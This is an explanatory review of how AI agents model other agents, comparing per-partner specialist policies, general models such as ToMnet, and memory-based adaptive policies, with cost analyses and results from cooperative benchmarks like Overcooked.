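# General models of other agents or a separate policy for each: what is cheaper to learn and what transfers

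## What it means to model other agents, and what it costs

Agent modelling is the study, within artificial intelligence, of how one agent predicts the behaviour of others. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a poker program, a warehouse robot or a person. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes in some part of the interaction so far and predicts something about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. The practice goes back at least to 1951, when George Brown described "fictitious play", in which each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy.

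An agent that has to deal with many others could learn a separate response to each of them, or it could learn once how agents generally behave and then work out the particulars of each new one from a little observation. Researchers hold three main positions on which approach takes less training and which transfers better to agents and tasks that training did not include. Some favour one general model, because agents have much in common and a general model avoids relearning the common part for each of them. Others favour a library of separate responses, because a single response used with every agent tends not to suit any of them well. A third group trains a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) that has a memory, lets it play with many different partners, and relies on training to produce whatever modelling the task rewards.

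### A kitchen with two cooks

Much of the recent evidence comes from Overcooked, a benchmark based on a simplified version of the video game of the same name. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The original experiments ran for 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the cooks delivered ten soups in that time. Later groups have changed some details. For example, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which introduced a training method called Fictitious Co-Play,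 has the cooks make tomato soup.

The original benchmark has five fixed layouts that test different things. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to keep out of each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages places one cook better for filling pots and the other better for delivering. In Coordination Ring, the two must get past each other between opposite corners, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone. Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, a strategy that is easy to miss. In all five, each cook sees the whole kitchen but not the rule the other cook follows.

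Formally, the kitchen is a game with a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so it treats a partner that has blocked the doorway five times in a row the same as one that never has. J(π, ρ) is the expected total reward when an agent with policy π acts beside a partner with policy ρ, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones. The best response to ρ is the policy π that maximizes J(π, ρ). For a mixture of partners, it is the policy with the highest average J, with each partner weighted by how often it appears.

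As an example with invented figures, suppose the agent that is learning, called the ego agent, is equally likely to be paired with a cook that only fills pots or a cook that only plates and serves. The pair delivers ten soups if the ego agent takes the missing job and none if it duplicates its partner's. A policy specialized for the pot-filler therefore averages five soups over the two partners. A reactive policy, which acts only on the current frame, might deliver seven with either partner by doing a bit of everything. A policy with memory could watch for the first tenth of the episode, take the missing job and deliver about nine. Knowing the partner's type is therefore worth about two soups here. The gain is smaller if the current frame already reveals the type, as it often will in a kitchen, where a cook holding an onion is probably the pot-filler.

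Wrong expectations also do more harm in a cooperative task, such as cooking together, than in a competitive one, such as chess. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the ego agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, it plans for the best joint outcome and expects 8, but the human blunders and both get 1. The ego agent benefits from an opponent's mistakes even when it doesn't expect them, but it has to anticipate a partner's mistakes to avoid losing points.

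The ego agent would benefit from knowing its partner's type, a term game theorists have used since the 1960s for the hidden facts that determine how a player behaves. In the strictest version, a type specifies the partner's entire policy. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler type, made up of two numbers that are redrawn each episode and set how often the partner can act when preparing ingredients and when serving.

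Given a list of candidate types, the ego agent can use Bayes' rule to infer which type another agent is. It starts with a prior probability for each type. After each action it observes, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the type would take that action, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose pot-fillers head for the onions 90 percent of the time and servers 30 percent. If both types start out equally likely, one trip to the onions raises the probability of a pot-filler to 75 percent, a second to 90 percent and a third to 96 percent. This is fast, but Albrecht and Stone note that the true type, or something close to it, has to be on the list. The rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the probabilities don't show when all of them are wrong.

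### Three designs

The most direct design is to train a specialist for each agent, a policy that approximates the best response to that agent or to a narrow group of similar ones. Specialists alone are enough only if the ego agent is told whom it is facing, so most versions add a selector that observes the partner and picks a specialist. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) cluster a pool of simulated cooks by how well they play together, train one specialist per cluster, and use a network that predicts the partner's intentions to choose among the specialists during play. They use specialists because a single policy that has to suit the entire pool often settles into static all-round behaviour, like the seven-soup cook above.

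A general agent model uses one set of parameters for every partner. It takes in some of a new agent's behaviour and returns predictions about that agent in particular. The standard example is ToMnet (2018), a neural network that learns to predict many different artificial agents. Acting on the predictions requires either a planner, which simulates the partner's likely moves and searches for the best reply, or a policy that receives the predictions as an extra input. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner. Its system describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, simulates the joint behaviour that each candidate list would produce, keeps the lists whose simulated behaviour matches what the partner did, and uses them to plan the next task.

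The third design has no separate part for modelling other agents. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next, takes in observations and chooses actions from that state. Mon-Williams and colleagues train such a network only on the shared reward, with a different partner in each episode and no training objective for predicting the partner. If the network learns to track the partner's speed, it does so because tracking it helps the pair deliver more soup.

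This is a case of meta-learning, or learning to learn. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system adapts to one task drawn from a collection. The outer loop trains the system to adapt better across the whole collection. Here, each partner is a task, so the inner loop is an episode with one cook, in which the memory changes but the weights do not, and the outer loop is ordinary training over many cooks.

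Much of the difference between these designs is a matter of degree. A selector that predicts the partner's intentions is an agent model with a coarse output. A general model that feeds a policy differs from a policy with memory mainly in that its training included an explicit prediction target. Albrecht and Stone count even a set of expert policies as "implicit modelling", since a policy that is optimal against one opponent encodes how that opponent behaves without predicting it. They note that implicit methods can merge modelling and planning, while explicit models are easier to inspect and can be used with several different planners. This reusability comes closest to a difference in kind, because a stored best response has the old task's reward built into it, while a record that the partner cannot lift heavy objects stays true when the task changes.

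### Playing with strangers

The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which one learner controls both cooks and improves them together, but such pairs develop private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. They can do no better than chance, which gives 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, sensible strangers should both choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play pairs instead settle on one of the nine levers worth a full point, and then fail with partners from another training run.

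Cross-play measures this failure by pairing agents from separate training runs and comparing their score with the self-play score. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten agents on each of the five kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the agents scored 259 with themselves and 257 with each other, but in Counter Circuit they scored 163 and 59. Much of that drop came from the agents' inexperience with the positions a stranger's habits led them into, rather than from clashing conventions. When the team trained the agents again, still in self-play but with starting positions taken from games between different agents, the Counter Circuit cross-play score rose to 140. A good score with strangers in Overcooked can therefore reflect broad familiarity with the kitchen rather than any understanding of the partner. Even after retraining, self-play scores were higher than cross-play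 scores by 44 points in Counter Circuit and 71 in Coordination Ring.

Two research communities study play with strangers. In one of them, ad hoc teamwork, the goal is to build an agent that can work well with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the field's assumptions: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates' policies, and a common objective, though teammates may also have other aims. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for the field, splits the work into generating a population of training teammates, training the agent with them, and scoring it with teammates it has never met. A low score may only mean that the teammate was weak, so the library divides each score by an estimate of what the best response to that teammate would earn.

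Zero-shot coordination, the setting of the lever game, is narrower than ad hoc teamwork. Several designers agree on a learning method, apply it separately, and then pair the resulting agents. These agents are all designed to work with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, whereas an ad hoc teammate can be any competent agent.

Researchers use "zero-shot" in different ways. Hu and colleagues mean that there is no time to update a policy after training. Mirsky and colleagues use a stricter reading, which rules out any change of behaviour during the interaction. Ni and colleagues call their system zero-shot even though it switches specialists mid-game, and keep "few-shot" for methods that use data from earlier episodes with the same partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues contrast no prior interaction with a few rounds of adaptation. The loosest reading is the most useful for comparing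 designs. Under this reading, a zero-shot score counts from the first episode with an unseen agent, and the weights stay fixed, but the ego agent may adjust within the episode. A few-shot score allows a small number of episodes with that agent first.

### Three costs

Claims that one design is "cheaper" often fail to distinguish three quantities, even though one can fall while another rises. The first is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that the system stores. The second is the training data the system needs before deployment, which includes games with the training partners and often the work of producing those partners. The third is the amount of interaction the system needs with a new agent before it responds well to that agent.

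| Design | Parameters stored | Data before deployment | Adaptation cost with a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, no selector | One policy per agent | Games with every agent | A new training run |
| Specialists with a selector | One policy per agent or cluster, plus the selector | Games with every cluster, and usually examples for the selector | Enough play to pick the nearest specialist |
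| General agent model | One model, plus a planner or policy | Usually behaviour from many agents | Enough observation to infer the particulars |
| One adaptive policy | One network | Games with many partners | Usually part of the first episode |

Data from human players is also much scarcer than data from simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded games between humans for each layout, so they described the kitchen to the learner through hand-made features to get a usable model of human play. By contrast, the timing tests in *JaxAHT* use 3 million steps of simulated play per run. The library cut the computing time for one such run from about 40 minutes to about 8, without changing the amount of data.

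A method with a low figure in one column can also have large requirements elsewhere. The capability estimates of Tisnikar and colleagues need no population of training partners and only a few tasks with the new partner, so their requirements appear low on every measure in the table. But the method needs a model of the environment good enough to simulate joint behaviour, and it needs further computation each time it draws an inference or makes a plan. The computation can be prohibitive even in a toy kitchen, where Carroll and colleagues could run their model-based planners on only two of the five layouts.

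## The case for one general model: parameters, training data and encounters

An ego agent that trains a separate policy for each cook in a shared kitchen learns the same facts about pots and counters every time, even if the cooks have different habits. A general model learns these facts once, and how much that saves has to be worked out separately for parameters, training data and time spent with a new cook.

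### Parameters

A best response depends on both the other agent and the task, so a full library for N agents and T tasks can need up to N × T policies. If the ego agent instead stores one model per agent and one description per task, and a planner combines them when needed, it stores only about N + T parts. For twenty partners and ten kitchens, the library holds up to 200 policies, while the planner uses 30 parts. A twenty-first partner adds up to ten policies to the library but only one model for the planner. A single general agent model reduces storage further, because it uses the same weights for every partner and keeps only a short record of each.

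The planner has to search at decision time, whereas a stored policy needs one pass through a network. For each move it could make, the planner has to predict the partner's move, work out the resulting state and reward, and repeat this several steps ahead. Each cook has six possible moves, so there are 36 joint moves per time step and about 60 million sequences of five steps, and a soup takes 20 steps just to cook. A planner can shorten the search by considering larger moves, such as fetching an onion, but it still does far more computation per move than a stored policy.

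The gap between 200 and 30 also holds only if every partner needs its own response, which is often untrue. When Ni and colleagues clustered ten simulated cooks in a layout called Large Room, they found three groups, so their system needed only three specialists there. It also needed four networks to predict intentions, one for each group and one for all groups together.

Specialists can also share weights. Suppose each policy has a body of 1 million parameters that processes the observation and an output stage of 10,000 that chooses the action. A hundred separate specialists have 101 million parameters in total, while a hundred output stages on one shared body have 2 million. The shared body is already a general component, so the designer is choosing how much to share.

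The N + T count also holds only if the ego agent stores facts about a partner that remain true across tasks, such as its goals or abilities, and can use them to predict the partner's actions in each new task.

### Training data and the break-even point

Suppose a general model requires C₀ units of some resource, such as training data, and then c more for each new agent, while a specialist requires C per agent. For N agents, the general model requires C₀ + cN in total and specialists require CN. If c is smaller than C, the general model requires less once N exceeds C₀/(C − c). For an ego agent that will only ever meet five others, specialists may require less in total if C₀ is large.

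*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026) reports numbers that fit this formula. It studies groups of learners, such as service robots in different buildings, that jointly train a common set of starting weights without sharing their raw experience. Each learner then adjusts those weights with one training step on its own data. In the experiments, the learners differ in the location they must reach. Because each learner acts alone rather than with partners, the example illustrates the accounting but doesn't show how much real partners have in common.

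Training on six goals took about 15,000 trajectories (recorded attempts) per learner, for a total of 90,000. The team then tested the starting weights on three goals outside the training set. Without adjustment, the weights produced an average return of 1.53, compared with 0.27 for random movement. A learner starting from scratch needed about 2,000 trajectories to reach the same level. If c is close to zero, the break-even point is 90,000/2,000, or about 45 new learners.

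An adjustment step based on 200 trajectories raised the return to 1.94, while a step based on 20 was too noisy to help. Counting those 200 trajectories as c moves the break-even point to 90,000/1,800, or 50 learners. That figure is probably too high, since a learner from scratch would presumably need more than 2,000 trajectories to reach 1.94. Beikmohammadi and colleagues likewise note that their comparison concerns the training needed to add one more agent, and that the shared training is worthwhile only if enough agents use it. Specialists also performed slightly better. With a large budget they reached the goal in about 90 percent of attempts, against 75 percent for the unadjusted weights and 86 percent after one well-estimated step.

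C₀ depends heavily on the training method. The 90,000 trajectories were for a simplified method that omits second derivatives, which describe how the adjustment step changes with the starting weights. The exact method needed about 1,000 trajectories for each estimate of the second-derivative term, compared with 10 for each of its other two estimates, and four of the ten runs still trained poorly.

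A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the general part of a model should be easy to adjust to each learner. Eight learners moved around a five-by-five grid, each with a different goal. Starting weights trained to be easy to adjust scored only 0.51 before any adjustment, but 0.79 after one adjustment step, compared with 0.68 after one step for weights trained to do well on average.

The value of C also varies with the kind of agent. Each specialist that Ni and colleagues trained took 40 million time steps of simulated play, but only one to two hours on a graphics processor, so a laboratory can train dozens of them. A person can't play nearly that much, since even 2,000 games would take 33 hours at one minute per game. The data argument is therefore strongest when newcomers are human, provided the designers can cover C₀ with something other than human games.

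Clustering weakens the argument, because C then applies once per group in a library instead of once per agent. If a thousand partners fall into three groups, the library needs three specialists, or 120 million steps at that rate, and a general model that needs more steps than this has no advantage in training data. The comparison depends more on how many different responses the agents call for than on how many agents there are.

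### Why pooled data helps

The break-even formula takes C₀ and c as given. Learning theory gives a reason to expect a small c when agents have something in common. Its standard set-up treats each agent as a separate prediction task and splits the predictor into two stages. A shared stage turns the raw observation into a few useful features, such as whether the pot is full and which cook is nearer the onions. An agent-specific stage turns those features into a prediction for one agent. Engineers do something similar in image recognition when they keep the early layers of a network trained on a large collection of photographs and retrain only the final layers for a new task.

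*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) shows that when N tasks share features, the number of examples needed for each task grows in proportion to a + b/N. Here a is the number that would be enough if the right features were already known, and b measures how large the set of possible features is. Suppose a is 100 and b is 10,000, ignoring constants. One agent alone then requires 10,100 examples, ten agents require 1,100 each, and a hundred require 200 each. The hundred agents together need 20,000 examples, compared with about a million if each were learned separately. Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features, so the pattern is not just a result of loose analysis.

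The same features can help with new tasks. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. However, the guarantee for new tasks has a stricter condition: the number of training tasks must be proportional to b, which in the example above could mean thousands of agents.

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) separates the two sources of error more precisely. For agents that were part of the training, the error from the shared stage typically falls with the square root of the total number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. For new agents, the paper's bound on that error falls only with the square root of the number of training agents, however long each recording is. To take an extreme case, if each agent only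 ever did one thing in one situation, watching it again would add nothing, and only observing more agents would help.

This would be discouraging for anyone with long recordings of a few agents. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, obtained a better result by adding assumptions about the training tasks. Without constants and logarithms, their bound on the extra error for a new agent is

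(1/ν) × √((S + N·A)/(n·N)) + √(A/m)

S is the complexity of the shared stage, and A is the complexity of an agent-specific stage. The learner has n observations of each of the N training agents and m observations of the new agent. The term ν (the Greek letter nu) measures diversity.

The first part of the bound divides S by n·N, the total number of observations, so both longer recordings and additional agents help. A contributes A/n to that part, which shrinks only when the learner sees more of each training agent, so observing a thousand agents for a second each would not be enough. Once the shared stage is accurate, the remaining error is √(A/m), which depends only on data from the new agent. Suppose S is 10,000, A is 10, and the two add up when someone learns both from scratch. A given accuracy then takes some multiple of 10 observations with the shared stage in place, and the same multiple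 of 10,010 without it.

Diversity here means how well the training agents, taken together, cover the features that a new agent might depend on. If every training cook only filled pots, the data would do little to teach the network the features that matter for predicting a server. Adding more copies of the same cook would not raise ν. If ν falls from 1 to 0.1, the first part of the error grows tenfold. Because error falls with the square root of the number of observations, making up for this would take a hundred times as many.

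Interaction with partners tends to violate the other conditions of the theorem:

- The shared features must exist, and the network must be able to represent them.
- Every agent must face the same distribution of situations. In a kitchen, the partner's habits help determine the situations, which is part of why the self-play agents in Gessler and colleagues' tests did so badly with strangers.
- The observations must be independent. Successive frames of a game are not, so 400 frames carry much less information than 400 separate observations.

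Baxter points out that low expected error across tasks does not rule out very poor performance on some of them. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is 0.05 if one new agent in ten has an error of 0.5 and the rest have none.

Pooling doesn't always help. Maurer and colleagues compare the guaranteed errors of pooled and separate learning when training tasks are plentiful. The ratio of pooled to separate error is √(k/D), where k is the number of shared features and D is the effective number of dimensions in the raw data. With 10 features and 1,000 dimensions, pooling cuts the guaranteed error to a tenth. With only about 10 dimensions it gains nothing, because the raw data is already as simple as the features. In one case they analyze, a safe guarantee needs far more than k²D tasks, which is 100,000 for 10 features and 1,000 dimensions. Real systems may need many fewer, but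 the partner pools that Ni and colleagues used contained only 5 to 75 agents. The theorems give a reason why sharing can help in such a pool, but they don't guarantee that it will.

### Encounters with a newcomer

The number of observations needed to identify a new agent's type grows slowly with the number of possible types. Suppose the agent is one of K types, all equally likely at first. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the true type against a rival by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two types. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the log odds in favour of the true type grow by an average of d per observation, where d is the average difference between the action's log probabilities under the two types.

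After t observations, the odds in favour of the true type over one rival are roughly e^(dt) to 1. The true type outweighs all K − 1 rivals together once e^(dt) is larger than K − 1, which takes about log(K)/d observations when there are more than a few types.

In the earlier example, the pot-filler heads for the onions 90 percent of the time and the server 30 percent. If the newcomer is a pot-filler, d is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.8. If all the other types were as easy to tell from the true one as the server is, 100 types would take about 6 observations, 10,000 about 12 and a million about 17. Reaching 95 percent certainty would take about 4 more in each case. If an ego agent instead tried one specialist per episode and inferred nothing from the partner's behaviour, the number of episodes it needed would grow in proportion to K.

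A library with a good selector makes the same inference just as quickly, but a general model can cover more types. Twenty independent yes-or-no traits produce just over a million combinations. A model that treats the traits separately can track twenty probabilities, while a library might need a policy for every combination that calls for a different response. Tisnikar and colleagues describe partners by separate traits in this way, using lists of capabilities.

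The estimate is optimistic when some rivals are hard to distinguish. If two types behave differently only in a situation that arises once in a hundred steps, telling them apart takes about a hundred times as long. This delay often hardly matters, because such similar types call for nearly the same response, unless a mistake in the rare situation has serious consequences. The estimate also assumes that the true type is among the candidates and stays fixed, which may fail when the other agent is also modelling the ego agent.

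### Sixteen rounds of signalling

A small game from Ni and colleagues allows an exact comparison of the designs. In each of 16 rounds, one player, Alice, sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Her partner Bob sees the signal but not the number. He can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass and score 0. He then learns the true number. Alice can also pass, but the calculations below assume that she always sends a signal and follows a fixed private code with a different signal for each number. There are 24 such codes, and unless stated otherwise Alice is equally likely to use any of them.

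| Bob's policy | Expected total | Code tables stored in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | None |
| One fixed specialist | −8 | 1 |
| Remembers revealed pairs | About 13 | None |
| Library of all 24 codes, with a selector | About 13 | 24 |
| Library of two codes, when Alice uses one of them | 15 | 2 |
| The right specialist | 16 | 1 |

If Bob has no memory, each signal is equally likely to mean any of the four numbers. A guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average, so he does best to pass every round. A specialist that always decodes signals with one fixed table scores 16 points over 16 rounds with the Alice it was trained for. With a random Alice, it is right only as often as a guess and loses 8 points on average.

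A Bob who remembers can pass when a signal is new and answer correctly when it comes back. He loses a point on each new signal, but only three times, because once he knows three pairs he can work out the fourth by elimination. On average he knows the whole code after a little more than four rounds, and his expected total is about 13. Most of this comes from remembering what this particular Alice's signals mean. A Bob who didn't know that each number has its own signal, and so couldn't use elimination, would still expect about 12.

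The same reasoning applies to the library of all 24 codes. The first revealed pair leaves 6 codes possible, a second leaves 2 and a third leaves 1. The library matches the remembering policy if its selector can pass while several codes remain. If the selector must always play one of the specialists, early wrong guesses reduce the total to about 12.2. Ni and colleagues' system for the kitchen has a similar handicap, since it starts each episode with a randomly chosen specialist.

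The two designs differ much more in storage. With ten numbers and ten signals there are 3,628,800 codes, and a complete library needs a table for each. The remembering policy needs only the same rule as before and a memory with ten entries. However, its expected score in a 16-round game is only about 8 points, because in about eight of the rounds it would be seeing a signal for the first time. General knowledge removes the storage problem here, but the policy still has to learn most of the code during the encounter.

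A small library can do better than the remembering policy if its designers know which partners to expect. Take two codes that differ on every signal, and suppose Alice is equally likely to use either. Bob passes in the first round, learns which code it is, and scores in the other 15. If Alice uses any of the other 22 codes, a selector that keeps playing one of its two tables would lose about 9 points on average, while one that detects that both tables are wrong can at best fall back on passing. The two-code library therefore beats the remembering policy only if Alice uses one of its codes at least 87 percent of the time when the selector falls back on passing, or 92 percent when it keeps playing a wrong table.

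The remembering policy works only if Alice keeps to one code. If she drew a new code every round, the revealed pairs would give no information about the next signal, and no policy could average more than 0. The efficiency argument therefore depends on agents sharing a structure that the ego agent can learn in advance, and on each agent's individual traits lasting long enough to be useful.

Even then, a single policy could earn 13 points in this game, but training may not find that policy. Passing every round is easy to learn and never loses anything, whereas memory brings no reward until the policy also learns when to trust it. The single policy that Ni and colleagues trained on the game settled into static play as the pool of Alices grew. A compact general solution exists when agents have enough in common, but a network still has to learn it from examples.

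## Networks trained to model any agent

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ToMnet, a network that learns a general model of agents from recordings of their behaviour. The name is short for "theory of mind network". Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and abilities to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The agents move around small grid mazes. In each training example, the network receives some past episodes of one unlabelled agent and the start of a new episode, and has to predict what that agent will do next.

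### How the ToMnet works

The ToMnet has three parts. A character network turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum, called the character embedding, has two or eight numbers and describes lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers. A mental-state network summarizes the agent's situation in the current episode so far, for example that it walked past the blue object five steps ago. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each of the agent's five possible actions, a probability that the agent will take each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit later.

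For the next action, the training loss is

−log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

Here a is the action the agent took, x is the state of the maze, the two e terms are the summaries, and π̂ is the probability the network gave that action. A probability of 50 percent for the action taken gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. The team added similar loss terms for the objects and the map, weighted all the terms equally, and averaged over the agents in each batch.

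Training adjusts the same weights in response to errors on every agent, so the weights capture what the agents have in common, and the character embedding has to encode how each agent differs. In Bayesian terms, the weights provide the prior and the embeddings the posterior.

A trained ToMnet therefore needs only a few episodes of observation to model a new agent, with no further training, but the initial training takes far more data. Most of the ToMnets trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in total, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists this need for data among the design's limitations. The system also needs agents to learn from, so for the later experiments the team trained 660 of them for over 100 million steps each and kept the better ones.

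### Agents with simple rules

In the first experiment, the best prediction of an agent's next move could be calculated exactly. Each agent ignored the maze and moved at random with its own fixed probabilities, so one might nearly always go left while another spread its moves evenly. These probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. If an agent has gone left in k of n observed moves, the Bayes-optimal probability that it goes left next is (k + α)/(n + 5α).

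With α at 0.01, nearly every agent repeats one move, so seeing an agent move left once raises the probability that it will move left again from 20 percent to 96 percent. With α at 3, agents are much more erratic, and the same observation raises that probability only to 25 percent. ToMnets trained on 1,000 agents of one kind came close to the right formula for that kind, although it was not built in.

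ToMnets trained on one kind of agent transferred to new individuals of that kind, but not nearly as well to agents of a different kind. After an erratic agent moved left, a network trained on repetitive agents would assign a 96 percent probability to a second move left, when the correct figure is 25 percent. A ToMnet trained on both kinds learned to infer which kind it was observing. This takes little evidence, because an erratic agent is about 20 times as likely as a repetitive one to make two different moves in a row.

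The next agents each planned the best route through a maze of four objects to the ones they valued, in practice usually a single favourite. Given one recorded episode of an agent, the ToMnet correctly predicted its behaviour in a new maze in the examples the team shows. In a harder version, the network received only one state and action from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more of these snapshots but were better than chance even with none, because any agent of this kind moves out of corners and takes an object if it is the only one it can reach.

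The team then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so they usually took the nearest object. The ToMnet could often distinguish these agents from the others after one episode. If an agent took a long route to an orange object, the network predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent took a green object by the shortest path, the network predicted that it would generally take a nearby object again. The mazes and agents were newly sampled, but each agent had one favourite among only four objects, so the network was in effect choosing from a handful of types.

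### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The third set of agents were neural networks, which got the most reward by visiting a marked square and then taking a favourite object. One kind was blind and received only its last action and reward. The other two kinds saw a five-by-five window around themselves, one with a memory and one without. The training set had 120 agents, covering the three kinds, four favourite objects and ten training runs. The test set had another 120 from ten further runs. The 120 agents in each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the team produced the different favourites by swapping the objects in a trained agent's input.

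The table shows the losses on the 120 test agents after four past episodes. Lower is better.

| Parts of the ToMnet in use | Next action | Object taken | Squares visited later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A uniform guess among the five actions would have a loss of 1.61. A loss of 1.12 is equivalent to giving the right action a probability of 33 percent every time, and a loss of 0.73 is equivalent to 48 percent. The full network did almost as well on new agents as on the agents it had trained with, where its loss was 0.72. When the team swapped the character embeddings of different agents, the loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than a uniform guess.

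The ToMnet's embeddings also showed a distinction that its designers had missed. When the designers added a penalty on the amount of information in the embeddings, the sighted agents without memory split into two groups, one that explored mazes by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

These results show transfer to new training runs of familiar kinds of agent. The test agents had the same designs, rewards and learning algorithm as the training agents and differed only in their random seeds.

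### A false-belief test

In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, Sally leaves an object in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands false beliefs predicts that Sally will look for it where she left it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test. An agent sees its favourite object, then walks away to a marked square. When it arrives, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens within two squares, the agent can see it and is much less likely to return to the object's old position. If the swap happens further away, the agent goes back there. ToMnet, the network that predicts the agent's behaviour, received the true positions throughout, so it would make the wrong prediction after an unseen swap if it ignored the agent's limited view.

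After training on 40 agents, the ToMnet predicted the right pattern for 40 new ones. Its predictions changed more gradually with distance than the agents' behaviour did, so the predictions still shifted somewhat after swaps that the agent could not have seen.

The pattern held even when the training recordings contained no swaps, so the network hadn't simply memorized how agents respond to them. But this doesn't show that it had a separate concept of belief. In ordinary episodes, an agent's next move depends on what is near it and what it has already passed. A network that had learned only this would also predict that the agent returns to the old spot. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to observing competent agents with limited views, not to any special feature of the network.

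They also trained a version to predict an agent's beliefs directly, as probabilities for where the agent would report each object to be. This required agents trained to report their beliefs, and they expect the method to scale poorly because such reports are scarce outside the laboratory.

### Writing the model by hand

A designer can instead write the model of other agents by hand. In Bayesian inverse planning, the designer assumes that agents plan towards a goal but sometimes make mistakes. A common version gives action a in state s, for an agent with goal g, the probability

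P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, g))

Q is the value of the action to an agent with that goal, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Bayes' rule then turns the observed actions into a probability for each goal.

For example, a cook stands between the onions and the dishes and can step towards either, with a penalty of 1 per step. A step the wrong way leaves the cook two steps further from the goal than a step the right way. With β at 1, a cook who wants onions steps towards them 88 percent of the time, and a cook who wants dishes does so 12 percent of the time. If both goals are equally likely at first, one step towards the onions raises the probability that the cook wants onions to 88 percent.

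Inverse planning needs no training population, and it works in a new kitchen as soon as the planner has the layout. The capability estimates of Tisnikar and colleagues use similar simulations. However, inverse planning requires a plan for every candidate goal, which can be slow, and its inferences are wrong when agents don't plan as the designer assumed. For example, it would attribute odd goals or a high error rate to an agent that explores by following the left-hand wall. The ToMnet identified the wall-followers without any assumption about planning, and it makes a prediction in a single pass.

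For the random agents, by contrast, a correct formula existed, and the ToMnet needed 640,000 training examples to approximate it. Training a model on that much data is worthwhile mainly when nobody can write down how the agents behave, or when planning for every goal takes too long.

### Models inside agents that act

The ToMnet observes the whole maze, earns no reward, and has no effect on the agents it predicts. A good predictor of this kind might be little use to a cook who can see only half the kitchen and whose moves change what the partner does. Rabinowitz and colleagues listed a limited view and use inside an acting agent as future work. Other researchers have since built models of other agents into agents that act, in three main ways.

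*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) uses the ego agent's own policy to model the other player, so it doesn't need a second network. The policy takes in the state, the ego agent's goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. To model the other player, the system runs the same network from that player's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimated goal to make the action the player just took more probable. In most of the experiments, it makes ten such adjustments per step, while the network's weights stay fixed until the episode ends.

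In one of the games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and both gain from coins in either secret colour and lose from coins in the third. A player that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of the other two colours is harmful. Two comparison networks learned to predict the partner's next action with about 50 percent accuracy, but this wasn't enough for them to respond well, and they collected as many harmful coins as coins in the partner's colour. The system with an explicit goal estimate collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour, though still fewer than a policy that received the true goal.

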